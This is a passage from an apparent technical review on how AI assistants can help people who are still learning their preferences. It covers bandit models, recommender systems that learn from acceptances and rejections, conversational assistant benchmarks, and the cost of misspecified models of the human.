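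A learner who does well without help can also make informative suggestions, though doing well doesn't guarantee that. The Gittins learner does well without help, and her suggestions carried more information than those of any other learner except win-stay-lose-shift.

Randomness can also help an observer, if it depends on the reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies simulated humans who know what they want but choose imperfectly. A long record of softmax choices can identify the reward where perfect choices reveal nothing, because only the softmax frequencies depend on how much better one option is than another. An ε-greedy learner's random pulls come at the same rate whatever the arms are worth, so they only make the reward harder to infer.

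Systematic mistakes can also be informative. A driving simulation in the same paper used four possible reward functions, which gave the observer 2 bits to learn. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed about 1 bit, because she left the road to overtake when her preference for speed was strong enough. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions and revealed almost nothing. As with win-stay-lose-shift, the observer learns more from the worse decision-maker only if it knows how she decides.

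### Noisy learners, graded rewards and choices that take effect

People follow win-stay-lose-shift only loosely. In *Using Heuristic Models to Understand Human and Optimal Decision-Making on Bandit Problems*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues gave 10 people 300 short two-armed problems each and tested how well five simple rules described their choices. A noisy version of win-stay-lose-shift fitted worst. For eight of the ten people, the best rule was that when neither arm has a clearly better record, they favour the less familiar arm at first and the more familiar one later. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 111 people stayed after a win and shifted after a loss, in games with three or four arms whose payoffs drifted over time. On average, they stayed after 81–82% of wins and shifted after 69–72% of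 losses.

An assistant can tolerate that much noise if it knows the rates. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) analyses a player who receives only distorted reports of the rewards. Suppose a learner stays after 82% of successes and shifts after 69% of failures. If an arm pays off with probability μ, she stays with it with probability 0.31 + 0.51μ, so the assistant can recover μ from how often she stays. But for arms that pay off 70% and 50% of the time, her rates of staying differ by only about 10 percentage points, and detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as much evidence. The paper's regret bound is correspondingly multiplied by 1/(0.82 + 0.69 − 1)², or about 3.8, but stays logarithmic in time.

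This calculation assumes that the learner departs from the rule at random. But someone who stays with an arm after a failure because it has usually done well is using her memory, so how often she departs from the rule will change as she gains experience. As she learns to choose better, she follows the rule less closely, which makes her choices harder to interpret.

Assuming rewards of 0 or 1 is less restrictive than it seems. *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (Hanna, Yang and Fragouli, 2021) shows that one bit per reward is enough for any rewards between 0 and 1 if the sender randomises. For a reward of 0.6, the sender sends a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0 otherwise, so the bit's expected value equals the reward. A learner who repeated her last choice with probability equal to its reward would therefore reveal enough.

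A fixed threshold could mislead the assistant about which arm is better. Suppose arm A always gives 0.6, while arm B gives 1 in 70% of rounds and 0 in the rest. A learner who stays whenever the reward exceeds 0.5 always stays with A but leaves B 30% of the time, although B has the higher average, 0.7. When the range of possible rewards is much wider than their typical variation, even a randomised single bit works poorly. For this case, Hanna and colleagues give a code that uses about 3 bits per reward, but a suggestion among four arms can carry at most 2.

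The most important condition is that the assistant doesn't have to follow the human's suggestions. Win-stay-lose-shift works well because the assistant can infer the last reward from a bad suggestion and then ignore the suggestion. If the two take turns pulling arms, the human's choices take effect. With the earlier two arms, which give a reward 70% and 50% of the time, an assistant that always pulls the better arm still gets a reward of 0 on 30% of its pulls. After each of those, the learner spends her own turn on the worse arm. This loses an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in reward every two rounds, or 0.03 per round. That is less than the 0.075 per round she loses alone, but regret again grows in proportion to time. The rewards from her own pulls also stay hidden from the assistant, because her next choice responds to the assistant's latest pull.

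When Chan and colleagues simulated turn-taking, assistance still reduced regret for learners using win-stay-lose-shift, though the strategy was less attractive than before. More deterministic learners remained easier to help.

### Asking for outcomes directly

Chan later wrote that Proposition 5 had seemed fairly obvious to him, although the paper calls the finding surprising. It does seem obvious that two players who share a reward can gain more from one informing the other than from that player choosing well alone. This suggests a simple design in which the system asks the person how the last trial went. A desk owner who presses one button for a comfortable morning and another for an uncomfortable one supplies the same bit of information as win-stay-lose-shift, and she can then suggest the layout she thinks best.

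Such reports would also be imperfect. Gajane and colleagues mention online advertising, where a click is a clear positive signal but a missing click may mean either dislike or a lost message. The correction for a noisy learner also works here if the designer knows how often satisfied users stay silent.

A learner can also report more than a score. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) found in *How to talk so AI will learn* that when speakers already know the rewards, naming an action works best for one immediate choice, while describing which features are good or bad helps more when the assistant must later act alone. A desk owner who has just discovered that the screen is too low could tell the assistant that as well as giving a score.

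Answering questions takes effort, however. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit player who incurs a fixed penalty to see each reward. The best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because an answer that isn't worth the penalty now won't be worth it later, when fewer rounds remain in which to use it. The penalty also makes worst-case regret over n rounds grow as n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2). For 10,000 rounds, that is about 464 instead of 100, ignoring constants.

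Nearly equal arms cause the increase. In an ordinary bandit problem, comparing them loses little reward, but when each answer carries a fixed penalty, that penalty is the same however small the difference between the arms. An interface should therefore avoid questioning people at length about options they like almost equally. It also shouldn't judge each question separately. One more answer rarely changes which arm looks best, so an assistant that counted only the immediate benefit would stop asking too soon. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many answers it would take to change the current choice, and keep asking while the total penalty for those answers is small compared with the expected loss from settling now. Their analysis assumes that the average rewards never change. If the desk owner's needs change after the questions have stopped, the assistant will have no reports to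 reveal it.

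## Helping a learner through recommendations

A recommender system only proposes items and the user decides whether to take them, so it can't override a bad choice the way an assistant that pulls the arms itself can ignore a bad suggestion. If the user turns an item down, neither she nor the system finds out how much she would have enjoyed it. The system therefore has to learn her tastes from her decisions while also making sure that she tries enough items to find out what she likes.

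### A user who accepts anything that might be best

In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) model this as a bandit with K arms. In each round the assistant recommends one arm, and the user accepts or rejects it. If she accepts, she receives a random reward and updates her opinion of that arm. The assistant sees her decision but never the reward. It has to identify the arm with the highest average reward in as few recommendations as possible, with an error probability of at most δ.

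For each arm i, the user keeps the average m_i of the rewards she has received and a confidence interval around it:

m_i ± √(Γ/n_i), where Γ = 2α · ln(ρn).

Here n_i is the number of times she has accepted arm i, and n is her total number of acceptances. A larger α widens her intervals and makes her more willing to explore, while ρ lets her confidence change over time. Setting both to 1 gives the intervals of UCB1, a standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm. She rejects an arm only if its interval lies entirely below another arm's interval.

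This makes her very lenient. Suppose α = ρ = 1 and she has accepted arm A 64 times and arm B 36 times. Then Γ is 2 ln 100, or about 9.2, and the intervals extend 0.38 on either side of A's average and 0.51 on either side of B's. She rejects B only if A's average is at least 0.89 higher than B's, which is a lot when individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

The assistant therefore learns little from an acceptance. The arm may be good, somewhat worse than another, or one she has hardly tried. A rejection shows that she has seen enough of two arms to tell them apart, and if both intervals contain the true averages, the rejected arm cannot be the best. But she receives no reward when she rejects an arm, so she learns nothing more about it.

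One of the simulations shows that acceptances are weak evidence of which arm is best. The assistant recommended all arms equally often and then chose the one with the most acceptances. It found the best arm in 57% of problems with 5 arms and in 9% of problems with 100 arms.

### Gathering acceptances, then eliminating on rejection

Yao and colleagues propose a method with two phases. In the first, the assistant recommends one arm until the user rejects it, then moves to the next, and starts over once she has rejected every arm. This phase is meant to give her experience with few wasted recommendations, so it eliminates no arms and ends when she has accepted a set number of recommendations. In the second phase, the assistant always recommends the remaining arm with the fewest acceptances and drops an arm the first time she rejects it, until only one is left, which it gives as its answer.

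The first phase has to be long because an inexperienced user's rejections are unreliable. For the standard user (α = ρ = 1), the probability that a rejection in the second phase is mistaken is at most 2/n after n acceptances. The second phase involves K − 1 rejections, so the probability that at least one is mistaken is at most 2(K − 1)/n. With five arms, lowering this bound to 0.01 requires 800 acceptances before the second phase begins, and lowering it to 0.001 requires 8,000.

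The number of recommendations grows in proportion to δ^(−1/α) as δ shrinks, or 1/δ for the standard user. An assistant that saw the rewards would need a number proportional only to log(1/δ). Going from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.001 multiplies the leading term by 10 for the standard user, but by only 1.5 for an assistant that sees the rewards. The difference arises because the user decides how wide the intervals are. An assistant that saw the rewards could apply a stricter standard before discarding an arm, whereas this one has to wait for the user's standard to become stricter as she gains experience.

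Any method needs at least roughly δ^(−1/α) acceptances. Yao and colleagues show this by constructing pairs of bandits that have different best arms but produce the same sequence of acceptances and rejections with probability at least 2δ. A method that stops much earlier must be wrong too often on one of the two. A more exploratory user reduces this number. With α = 2, making δ ten times smaller multiplies the leading term by only 3.2. But her wider intervals take longer to separate, so the second phase lasts longer.

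The simulations used 1,000 random problems per setting, with α = 1 and a best arm that led the next by 0.5. The baseline was track-and-stop, an algorithm that achieves the logarithmic rate when it receives real rewards. Here it had to treat acceptances and rejections as rewards.

| Arms | Permitted error δ | Two-phase method: recommendations (success) | Track-and-stop: recommendations (success) |
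|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 737 (100%) | 1,069 (97.1%) |
| 5 | 0.01 | 940 (100%) | 1,153 (95.9%) |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10,449 (100%) | 16,523 (96.5%) |
| 100 | 0.01 | 20,344 (100%) | 27,548 (93.0%) |
| 100 | 0.005 | 40,246 (100%) | 37,931 (97.0%) |

With 100 arms, halving δ from 0.01 to 0.005 almost exactly doubled the number of recommendations, because the first phase accounted for 19,800 of the 20,344. At δ = 0.1, most recommendations were made in the second phase, and the 1/δ term had little effect on the total. Track-and-stop finished sooner at the strictest setting, but it was wrong in 3% of problems, six times the permitted rate.

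Letting the user gain experience first isn't enough if the assistant then misinterprets her responses. When track-and-stop took over after the same first phase, with 100 arms and δ = 0.01, it found the best arm in only 18% of problems.

The two-phase method is also more cautious than most problems require, since it succeeded every time even when δ allowed one failure in ten. For a less exploratory user (α = 0.8), 100 arms and δ = 0.01, the method made 238,579 recommendations in total with the prescribed first phase. Making that phase much shorter cut the total to 8,660, and the method still succeeded in 99.9% of problems. The lower limit describes the worst case, so a designer who can test on typical users may need far fewer recommendations.

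Even 737 recommendations for five options is far too many for someone choosing a desk layout. That number is more plausible on a video app, where an arm can be a whole category of items, as Yao and colleagues suggest. They also tested users who answered at random 10% of the time. With these users, the assistant has to wait for several rejections before dropping an arm, but with 100 arms and δ = 0.05 it still succeeded in 96.5% of problems, compared with 93.0% for track-and-stop.

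### A user who rejects what she cannot judge

The user in this model gives unfamiliar items the benefit of the doubt. Someone reviewing a large rewrite of her code may do the opposite and reject it because checking it would take too long. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give such a user the acceptance probability

P(accept) = σ(κ · [ΔV − b · g(x)]).

ΔV is how much more she values the proposal than what she has now, and x is how far the proposal departs from what she has now. The function g converts that distance into effort, b is the weight she gives to effort, and κ sets how decisively she responds. The logistic function σ converts the result into a probability.

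In this model too, the most useful proposals for learning about the user are often ones she rejects. In one of the paper's examples, κ = 1, b = 0.5, g(x) = x² and the value gain equals the distance x. She is as likely to accept as to reject at x = 2, but her answer is most informative about b at roughly x = 3, where she accepts only about 17% of the time. Her answer there carries about three times as much information about b as it does at x = 2. A small change reveals little about b because it takes hardly any effort to check, and a huge one reveals little because she is almost certain to reject it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the most informative distance always lies where she is more likely to reject than to accept.

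The person in this model has fixed preferences and a fixed capacity to evaluate, so she isn't a learner. The model still shows a problem with eliminating every item she rejects. If she turns down a good item because it is hard to assess, the two-phase method discards it permanently. In simulations where the effort of evaluation was the main obstacle, an assistant that looked two proposals ahead did better than ones that ignored this effort or considered only the next answer.

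### Choosing between two items with unfinished tastes

The two-phase method counts recommendations, so it treats a round spent on a very bad item like any other. It also treats every arm as separate, although someone who has watched ten comedies knows something about the eleventh. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes both. Each item is now a list of d features, and the user's reward is the sum of those features weighted by her tastes θ, plus noise. In each round the assistant offers two items. She picks one using her current estimate of θ, possibly with a bonus or penalty for unfamiliarity, then experiences the reward and revises her estimate. The assistant sees only which item she picked, and its regret is the total amount by which both offered items fall short of the best one.

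How well she can judge an item depends on what she has tried before. Ignoring constants, after t rounds her error about a particular feature, or combination of features, is at most

t^γ / √v,

where v measures how much experience she has had of it. The exponent γ (unrelated to the discount factor) measures how slowly she learns and how strongly unfamiliarity sways her choices. Suppose γ = 0. After 10,000 rounds, her error is at most 0.02 for a feature with v = 2,500 but 0.5 for one with v = 4. Since the whole list of weights has length 1, an error of 0.5 can easily reverse a choice.

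Suppose an assistant shows someone mostly comedies because her first few choices happened to favour them. She learns to judge comedies well but remains a poor judge of documentaries. When the assistant finally offers a documentary she would love, she picks the comedy beside it. The assistant takes this as evidence that she prefers comedies and shows fewer documentaries, so she gets no better at judging them. Unlike random noise, her error doesn't average out over more rounds of the same recommendations.

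The remedy of Yao and colleagues builds on the ellipsoid method, a technique from linear programming. Imagine every possible θ as a point in a ball. If the user knows her tastes and prefers item a to item b, then θ · (a − b) is positive, so θ lies on one side of a plane through the ball. The assistant discards the other side, draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and chooses the next pair so that the plane cuts the new ellipsoid where it is widest. For a user who knows her tastes exactly, the error after T comparisons is at most

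2√(d − 1) · exp(2/d − T/(2d²)).

With five features, about 320 comparisons are enough to bring it below 0.01.

A learner may answer wrongly, so the discarded side might contain the true θ. The assistant therefore shifts the plane by a margin large enough to cover her possible error, which removes less of the ellipsoid. If the shifted cut would achieve little, the assistant ignores her answer and uses the round to broaden her experience. It offers two items that combine the direction she knows best with opposite amounts of the direction she knows least, so she gains experience of the unfamiliar direction whichever she picks. After a set number of rounds, the assistant stops exploring and recommends what it believes is best.

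The regret of this method grows on the order of d² · T^(1/2+γ). For T = 10,000, ignoring constants and the factor d², that is 100 at γ = 0 and 1,000 at γ = 0.25. At γ = 0.5 it is 10,000, the same order as the number of rounds, so the guarantee is useless. This is because the user's error can remain large. Even if all her experience over 10,000 rounds concerned a single feature, the limit on her error would be 100/√10,000 = 1, as large as her tastes.

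No method can do better than the order of √T, so the result is close to the best possible in T for users with γ near zero. It is an open question whether a better method exists for slower learners. The factor d² also matters in practice. With 20 features it is 400, so even at γ = 0 the bound is larger than the number of rounds, T, until T reaches 160,000.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with five features over 10,000 rounds, and the method could use the first 1,500 to explore. Regret rose with γ, as the theory predicts. A user with little prior experience of some features needed more exploration, but this added little regret. The method had lower regret than three existing algorithms for learning from pairwise choices. One of them, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, performed reasonably well with experienced users but much worse when the user knew little about some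 features, because it does nothing to improve her judgement. Each result averages ten runs on a single randomly drawn θ, so the results illustrate the theory but don't show how large the advantage would typically be.

### Conversational assistants

When a recommender system only offers items, the user can learn only from what she consumes. A language model can also show her examples or explain a feature before she chooses. Most tests of such assistants assume that the user knows what she wants and has only left out some details, so a good question is enough to get them. Several studies from 2026 instead simulate users who can't yet answer such questions.

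Saracay and colleagues study this kind of help most directly. Besides the sweater study, they built a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user has a target item taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter to her. She can state some preferences when asked, forms others only after seeing examples, and forms the rest only after an explanation. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences she has formed by then, and the pair succeeds if she picks her target.

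Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 94.3% of cases when it received all the preferences at the start, but in only 27.6% when it had to help the user form them. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases when users had only left out details, so that questions could bring out every preference, and in 27.7% when users were still learning and some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for any kind of product.

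The models asked many questions and showed examples, but they almost never explained anything, and their examples often repeated features the user knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the example items with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, because the benchmark uses another model to detect which features a message mentions, and that model was only 74% accurate for questions.

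The user also missed good recommendations, either because she could not yet recognise the right item or because the assistant had described it poorly. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the target item among its five suggestions in 65% of cases, but the user picked it in only 56%. With complete descriptions and fully formed preferences, her choices were better than the assistant's top recommendations, which is a good reason to let her decide.

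*AcCoRD* (2026) tests assistants in shopping and travel conversations that include both kinds of preference. A user may have left out her shoe size, which the assistant can learn by asking. She may also want a feature that she thinks of only when the assistant mentions it. In shopping, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.804 out of 1 on preferences of the first kind and 0.226 on those of the second. In travel, it scored 0.884 and 0.651. The gap may be smaller in travel because an assistant choosing among about 14 options is more likely to mention the right feature than one searching 1.2 million products. The 0.226 is also rather uncertain, because the 100 shopping scenarios contained only about 35 preferences of the second kind. Prompting the models to consider what they didn't know about the user did not consistently improve the results.

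Training may work better than prompting. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models with a simulated user whose wishes form a tree, from vague ones ("an animal") to specific ones ("a tabby cat"). The user can state only the wishes they have discovered, and discovers a more specific one when the assistant asks about it directly or shows them something that fits. Training rewards the assistant for each new discovery and penalizes long answers. This raised Qwen3-8B's discovery score in creative writing to 45.2, from 39.0 with prompting alone, but Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing in technical writing. The best results came from models that alternated between offering several options and refining one.

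Kim and colleagues also tested a trained model on people, so their study is the strongest evidence that such training can work outside simulations. They asked 75 participants to write a story, poem or essay with one of three assistants. 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original model with a prompt. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. Participants also spent less time with the trained model, though some found its options overwhelming.

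These simulated users are learners in a limited sense. In CoShop, the simulated user forms a preference after one suitable message and never forgets or revises it. In *AcCoRD*, the simulated user's instructions contain the unformed preference from the start, but the user must not reveal it until the assistant mentions the feature, so the preference works like an omitted detail that direct questions can't elicit. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model the discovery of existing wishes, not the construction of new ones. They found that people truly reversed a preference in only 4 of their 75 conversations, which supports the assumption for writing tasks of about 15 minutes but is little evidence about tastes that develop over months. When people construct their wishes during the exchange, the assistant has more influence over what they end up wanting. A benchmark that scores agreement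 with a target fixed in advance cannot measure that influence.

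## Checking what a wrong model of the learner costs

The assistants in the bandit and recommendation studies mostly worked with the kind of user they were designed for. Someone who learns differently may gain less from the same assistant, or do worse than they would alone. Designers can estimate this loss before recruiting users by running a cross-test. They train one assistant for each of several simulated humans, pair every assistant with every human, and compare each pair's reward with what that human earns alone.

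### Six assistants and six humans

Chan and colleagues ran such a test with the assistants they had trained for 50-round games on a four-armed bandit. In the table, each of the first six rows is for the human who actually played, and each column is for the human the assistant expected. Each entry is the change in total reward compared with the actual human playing alone. The last two rows summarise those six.

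| Actual human | ε-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
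| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisily optimal | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −1.15 | −0.81 |
| Worst | −1.09 | −1.19 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −3.09 | −3.95 |

The most harmful mistake is to assume that an ε-greedy learner already knows what she wants. She gains 2.13 from an assistant with the right model but loses 3.95 with one that makes this assumption, and assistants with other wrong models don't help her either. An assistant that trusts her early favourites can stop her from finding out that they are bad. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, this can keep the learner and the assistant on the worse arm forever.

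An assistant that assumes the human is noisily optimal hurts four of the five learners and helps only the upper-credible-limit learner. For the win-stay-lose-shift learner, regret is 3.5 when the assistant has the right model of the learner. The table implies that regret is about 7.3 with no assistant and about 9.2 with one that assumes noisy optimality.

An assistant with the wrong model of how a person learns usually does better than one that assumes the person is noisily optimal and not learning. It does better in 16 of the 20 possible mismatches between the assumed and actual learner. Three of the exceptions involve the assistant built for the Gittins index strategy, which does worse when the learner uses win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling or the upper credible limit. The fourth is the win-stay-lose-shift assistant paired with an upper-credible-limit learner. But in 11 of the 20 mismatches,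 the learner would have earned more without an assistant.

The assistant built for the ε-greedy learner is the safest of the six. It helps all four learners who have much room to improve, and it also slightly helps the noisily optimal human. Chan and colleagues call this intriguing but do not explain it. One plausible reason is that an ε-greedy learner tries few arms, so her assistant has to explore for her and then find out which arm she favours. That approach would also work for many other people.

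The Gittins assistant, by contrast, lowers the performance of every human except the upper-credible-limit learner. The paper describes the harm as across the board, but its table shows a gain of 0.74 for that learner. The assistant loses 0.71 with the human it was meant for because of a training error, which may also explain some of the other losses in its column.

Other entries also point to training error. A learner who uses Thompson sampling does slightly better with the win-stay-lose-shift assistant than with the one trained for her, and an upper-credible-limit learner does slightly better with the Thompson sampling assistant. If each assistant were a true best response to its human, no other assistant could do better on average. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan regrets leaving out most of his checks against exact solvers. Differences of a few tenths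 therefore mean little, and one of the four exceptions, the Gittins assistant with a win-stay-lose-shift learner, is a difference of only 0.24.

### When a small error in the model stays small

A cross-test of six very different strategies can't show whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong or badly wrong inferences. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that either can happen.

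Their negative result concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model of the human and any set of observed actions, there is a human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted and actual behavior (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) can be arbitrarily small in every state and for every reward function. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters still exceeds half its largest possible value. This error doesn't depend on an unlucky sample, because every observed action is the one the human was most likely to take.

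An example in the paper's appendix shows how. Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a person with θ near 0 likes low numbers while one with θ near 1 likes high ones. The observer sees a single action close to 1 and infers a high θ. But suppose that if this person's θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within a tiny interval around the observed one. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she chooses from it only about 0.1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.02. Yet the observed action is now overwhelming evidence for a θ near 0.

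Nobody is likely to have a quirk that sits exactly on the actions the observer happened to record. Hong and colleagues therefore also look for conditions that rule out such cases, and find that two are enough:

- A single value of θ explains the data best under the true model of the human.
- The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c > 0. This has to hold for both the true and the assumed model.

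Under these conditions, with θ* the true parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones,

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D,

where D is the KL divergence between the true and assumed behaviour, averaged over the states the human visits. If c = 1 and D = 0.02, as in the example with the quirk, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is no more than about 0.2. The squared error grows at most linearly with D, so halving D halves the bound on the squared error but reduces the bound on the typical error by only 29%.

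The curvature condition roughly means that if an action becomes less appealing as some reward rises, it can't become more appealing as that reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail in a simple navigation problem, without any contrived quirk. It also fails when a person is still learning her preferences. Her first choice has the same probability whatever θ is, so there is no curvature, and there may be very little for some time afterwards, which makes the guarantee weakest in the early rounds, when an assistant most needs it.

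The experiments are more encouraging. In three small gridworlds, the simulated human overestimated her control over her movements or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer inferred the landing pad's location from the flying of a pilot who misjudged the engines or hadn't finished training. In every case the error in the inferred reward rose gradually as D increased. Hong and colleagues also collected flights from 10 people and trained a model to imitate them. The inferred reward improved steadily as they moved the observer's model of the pilot from near-optimal flying towards this imitation.

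These tests are weaker evidence about learners than they may seem. The half-trained pilot had not fully learned to fly, but she knew where she wanted to land, and her skill stayed fixed while the observer watched. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) points out that a model that was right at the start goes out of date if the human keeps learning. A designer who fits a fixed model to data from a user's first week should therefore test it again on data from her fourth.

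### Which errors do most harm

In *Human irrationality*, Chan and colleagues compared how much reward inference suffers from people's biases and from modelling those biases wrongly. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and a focus on the single best moment. Each acted in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. An observer with the correct model inferred the reward about as well from most biased people as from a rational one, and sometimes better. An observer that treated everyone as noisily rational did much worse, and this difference was far larger than any difference between the biases. In some cases it would have done better to keep its prior.

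For example, a short-sighted person in a gridworld might walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer that assumes she considered both concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the larger one.

Still, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even the wrong model of short-sightedness helped. An observer could assume that the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead when she actually discounted later rewards too steeply, or the reverse, and still infer more. This agrees with the grid experiment of Giles and Chan, in which an observer could misjudge a learner's settings and still infer her preferences quite well. In the cross-test of assistants, though, using the wrong kind of learning model often reduced the reward.

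An assistant can also misjudge a person's purpose, for example by mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching, or misjudge which options she had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study errors about options in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). In their example, a shopper buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because she hasn't noticed the cheaper one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices. An assistant is especially likely to make this error with people who are still learning. For example, someone who always works at a low desk may not know that it can be raised.

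Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by whether the person knew of the best option and how her actual options overlapped with those the robot assumed. They then measured how much less reward a simulated robot got than one that knew her options. Each average below comes from only 24 trials.

| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
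| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is large because of rare but large losses, up to 24.7. Only in that row can the person's choice be the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. When that happens, the robot infers that she wants the opposite of what she wants.

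Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes this reversal less likely. For a learner who doesn't know about the best option, this is safer, but the loss is still 0.228. They also advise a robot to fall back on a safe policy if it sees a choice it had thought impossible. A robot would rarely see such a choice in a bandit problem. When rewards are hidden, for example, any sequence of suggestions fits win-stay-lose-shift, since every repetition could have followed a success and every switch a failure. An assistant would have to look over many rounds for choices that are improbable under its model.

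A correct model doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated users who feel losses more strongly than gains and give too much weight to unlikely outcomes. The assistant saw which class of outcome each pull produced but not how much the user valued it. It knew the user's biases exactly and tried to remove them from its estimates.

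Over 300 rounds with two arms, a biased user averaged 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the assistant when the riskier arm was better, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). An unbiased player averaged 100.44. When the safer arm was better, the biased user averaged 161.41 alone, more than the unbiased player's 155.94, but 159.18 with the assistant, which corrected her caution even though it was useful there. Testing only problems where the riskier arm was better would not have revealed this loss.

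### How people learn with an assistant

All these humans except the Lunar Lander pilots followed strategies written by researchers. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied how people behave when an assistant advises them. They asked 52 people to play games of 30 pulls on six slot machines. Each player first named a machine, then saw an algorithm's suggestion and made the final choice. The algorithms learned from the rewards, unlike the assistants in Chan and colleagues' bandit.

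| Algorithm | Regret when playing alone |
|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | 23 |
| UCB that explores less as the game nears its end | 22 |
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | 36 |
| Greedy, with 90% random choices | 40 |

People playing alone also had an average regret of 23. Only the second algorithm in the table improved on that when paired with a person, and the pair did better than either did alone. The pair's regret was about 6 points lower than with ordinary UCB, although the two algorithms differ by only 1 point on their own. The 10% greedy algorithm is far worse than UCB on its own, but people did about equally well with either.

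People switched to the suggested machine immediately in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once a game, but the advice affected their later choices. Without advice, they took an average of 5.4 pulls to try a machine the best adviser would have suggested. With its advice, they took fewer than 2. The simulated humans in the cross-test can't reproduce this effect because they react to rewards but not to the assistant's advice itself.

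Pandya and colleagues also sorted the participants by hand into 21 who explored widely and then settled on one or two machines, and 31 who kept exploring at much the same rate. In the group that settled, 57% got their best score with the version of UCB that gradually stops exploring, and 7% with the 10% greedy algorithm. In the group that kept exploring, the figures were 16% and 39%. This suggests that people do best with an adviser that explores as they do. The evidence is weak, though, because a single lucky game can decide someone's best score, and the group that kept exploring had about the same average regret with both algorithms.

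The machines' average payoffs stayed fixed in those games, but people's tastes may change. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rate 50 comics from five series on a scale from 1 to 9. One group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and another group of 38 saw the same comics in blocks, ten from one series at a time. If enjoyment of each series had been fixed, its average rating should have been the same in both groups. The averages differed significantly for three of the five series, by 0.29 to 0.57 points, within a session of less than half an hour.

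The averages also hid opposite effects. People who read comics every day gave higher ratings when the comics came in blocks, while less frequent readers preferred the rotation, by up to 1.5 points. We can't tell from the study whether people grew bored, developed a taste for something or got tired. Whatever the cause, a model in which a learner gradually discovers a fixed θ can be wrong about θ as well as about how she learns.

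Laidlaw and colleagues show how to use evidence from people in a cross-test. They recorded five people building houses in Minecraft and compared eight models of human behavior with the recordings. Two models that planned almost optimally predicted people's actions badly and worked too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while people finished 80%. Models that only imitated people predicted their next actions best but worked too slowly, and the most accurate finished 41%. A model that combined imitation with planning predicted almost as well and finished 75%.

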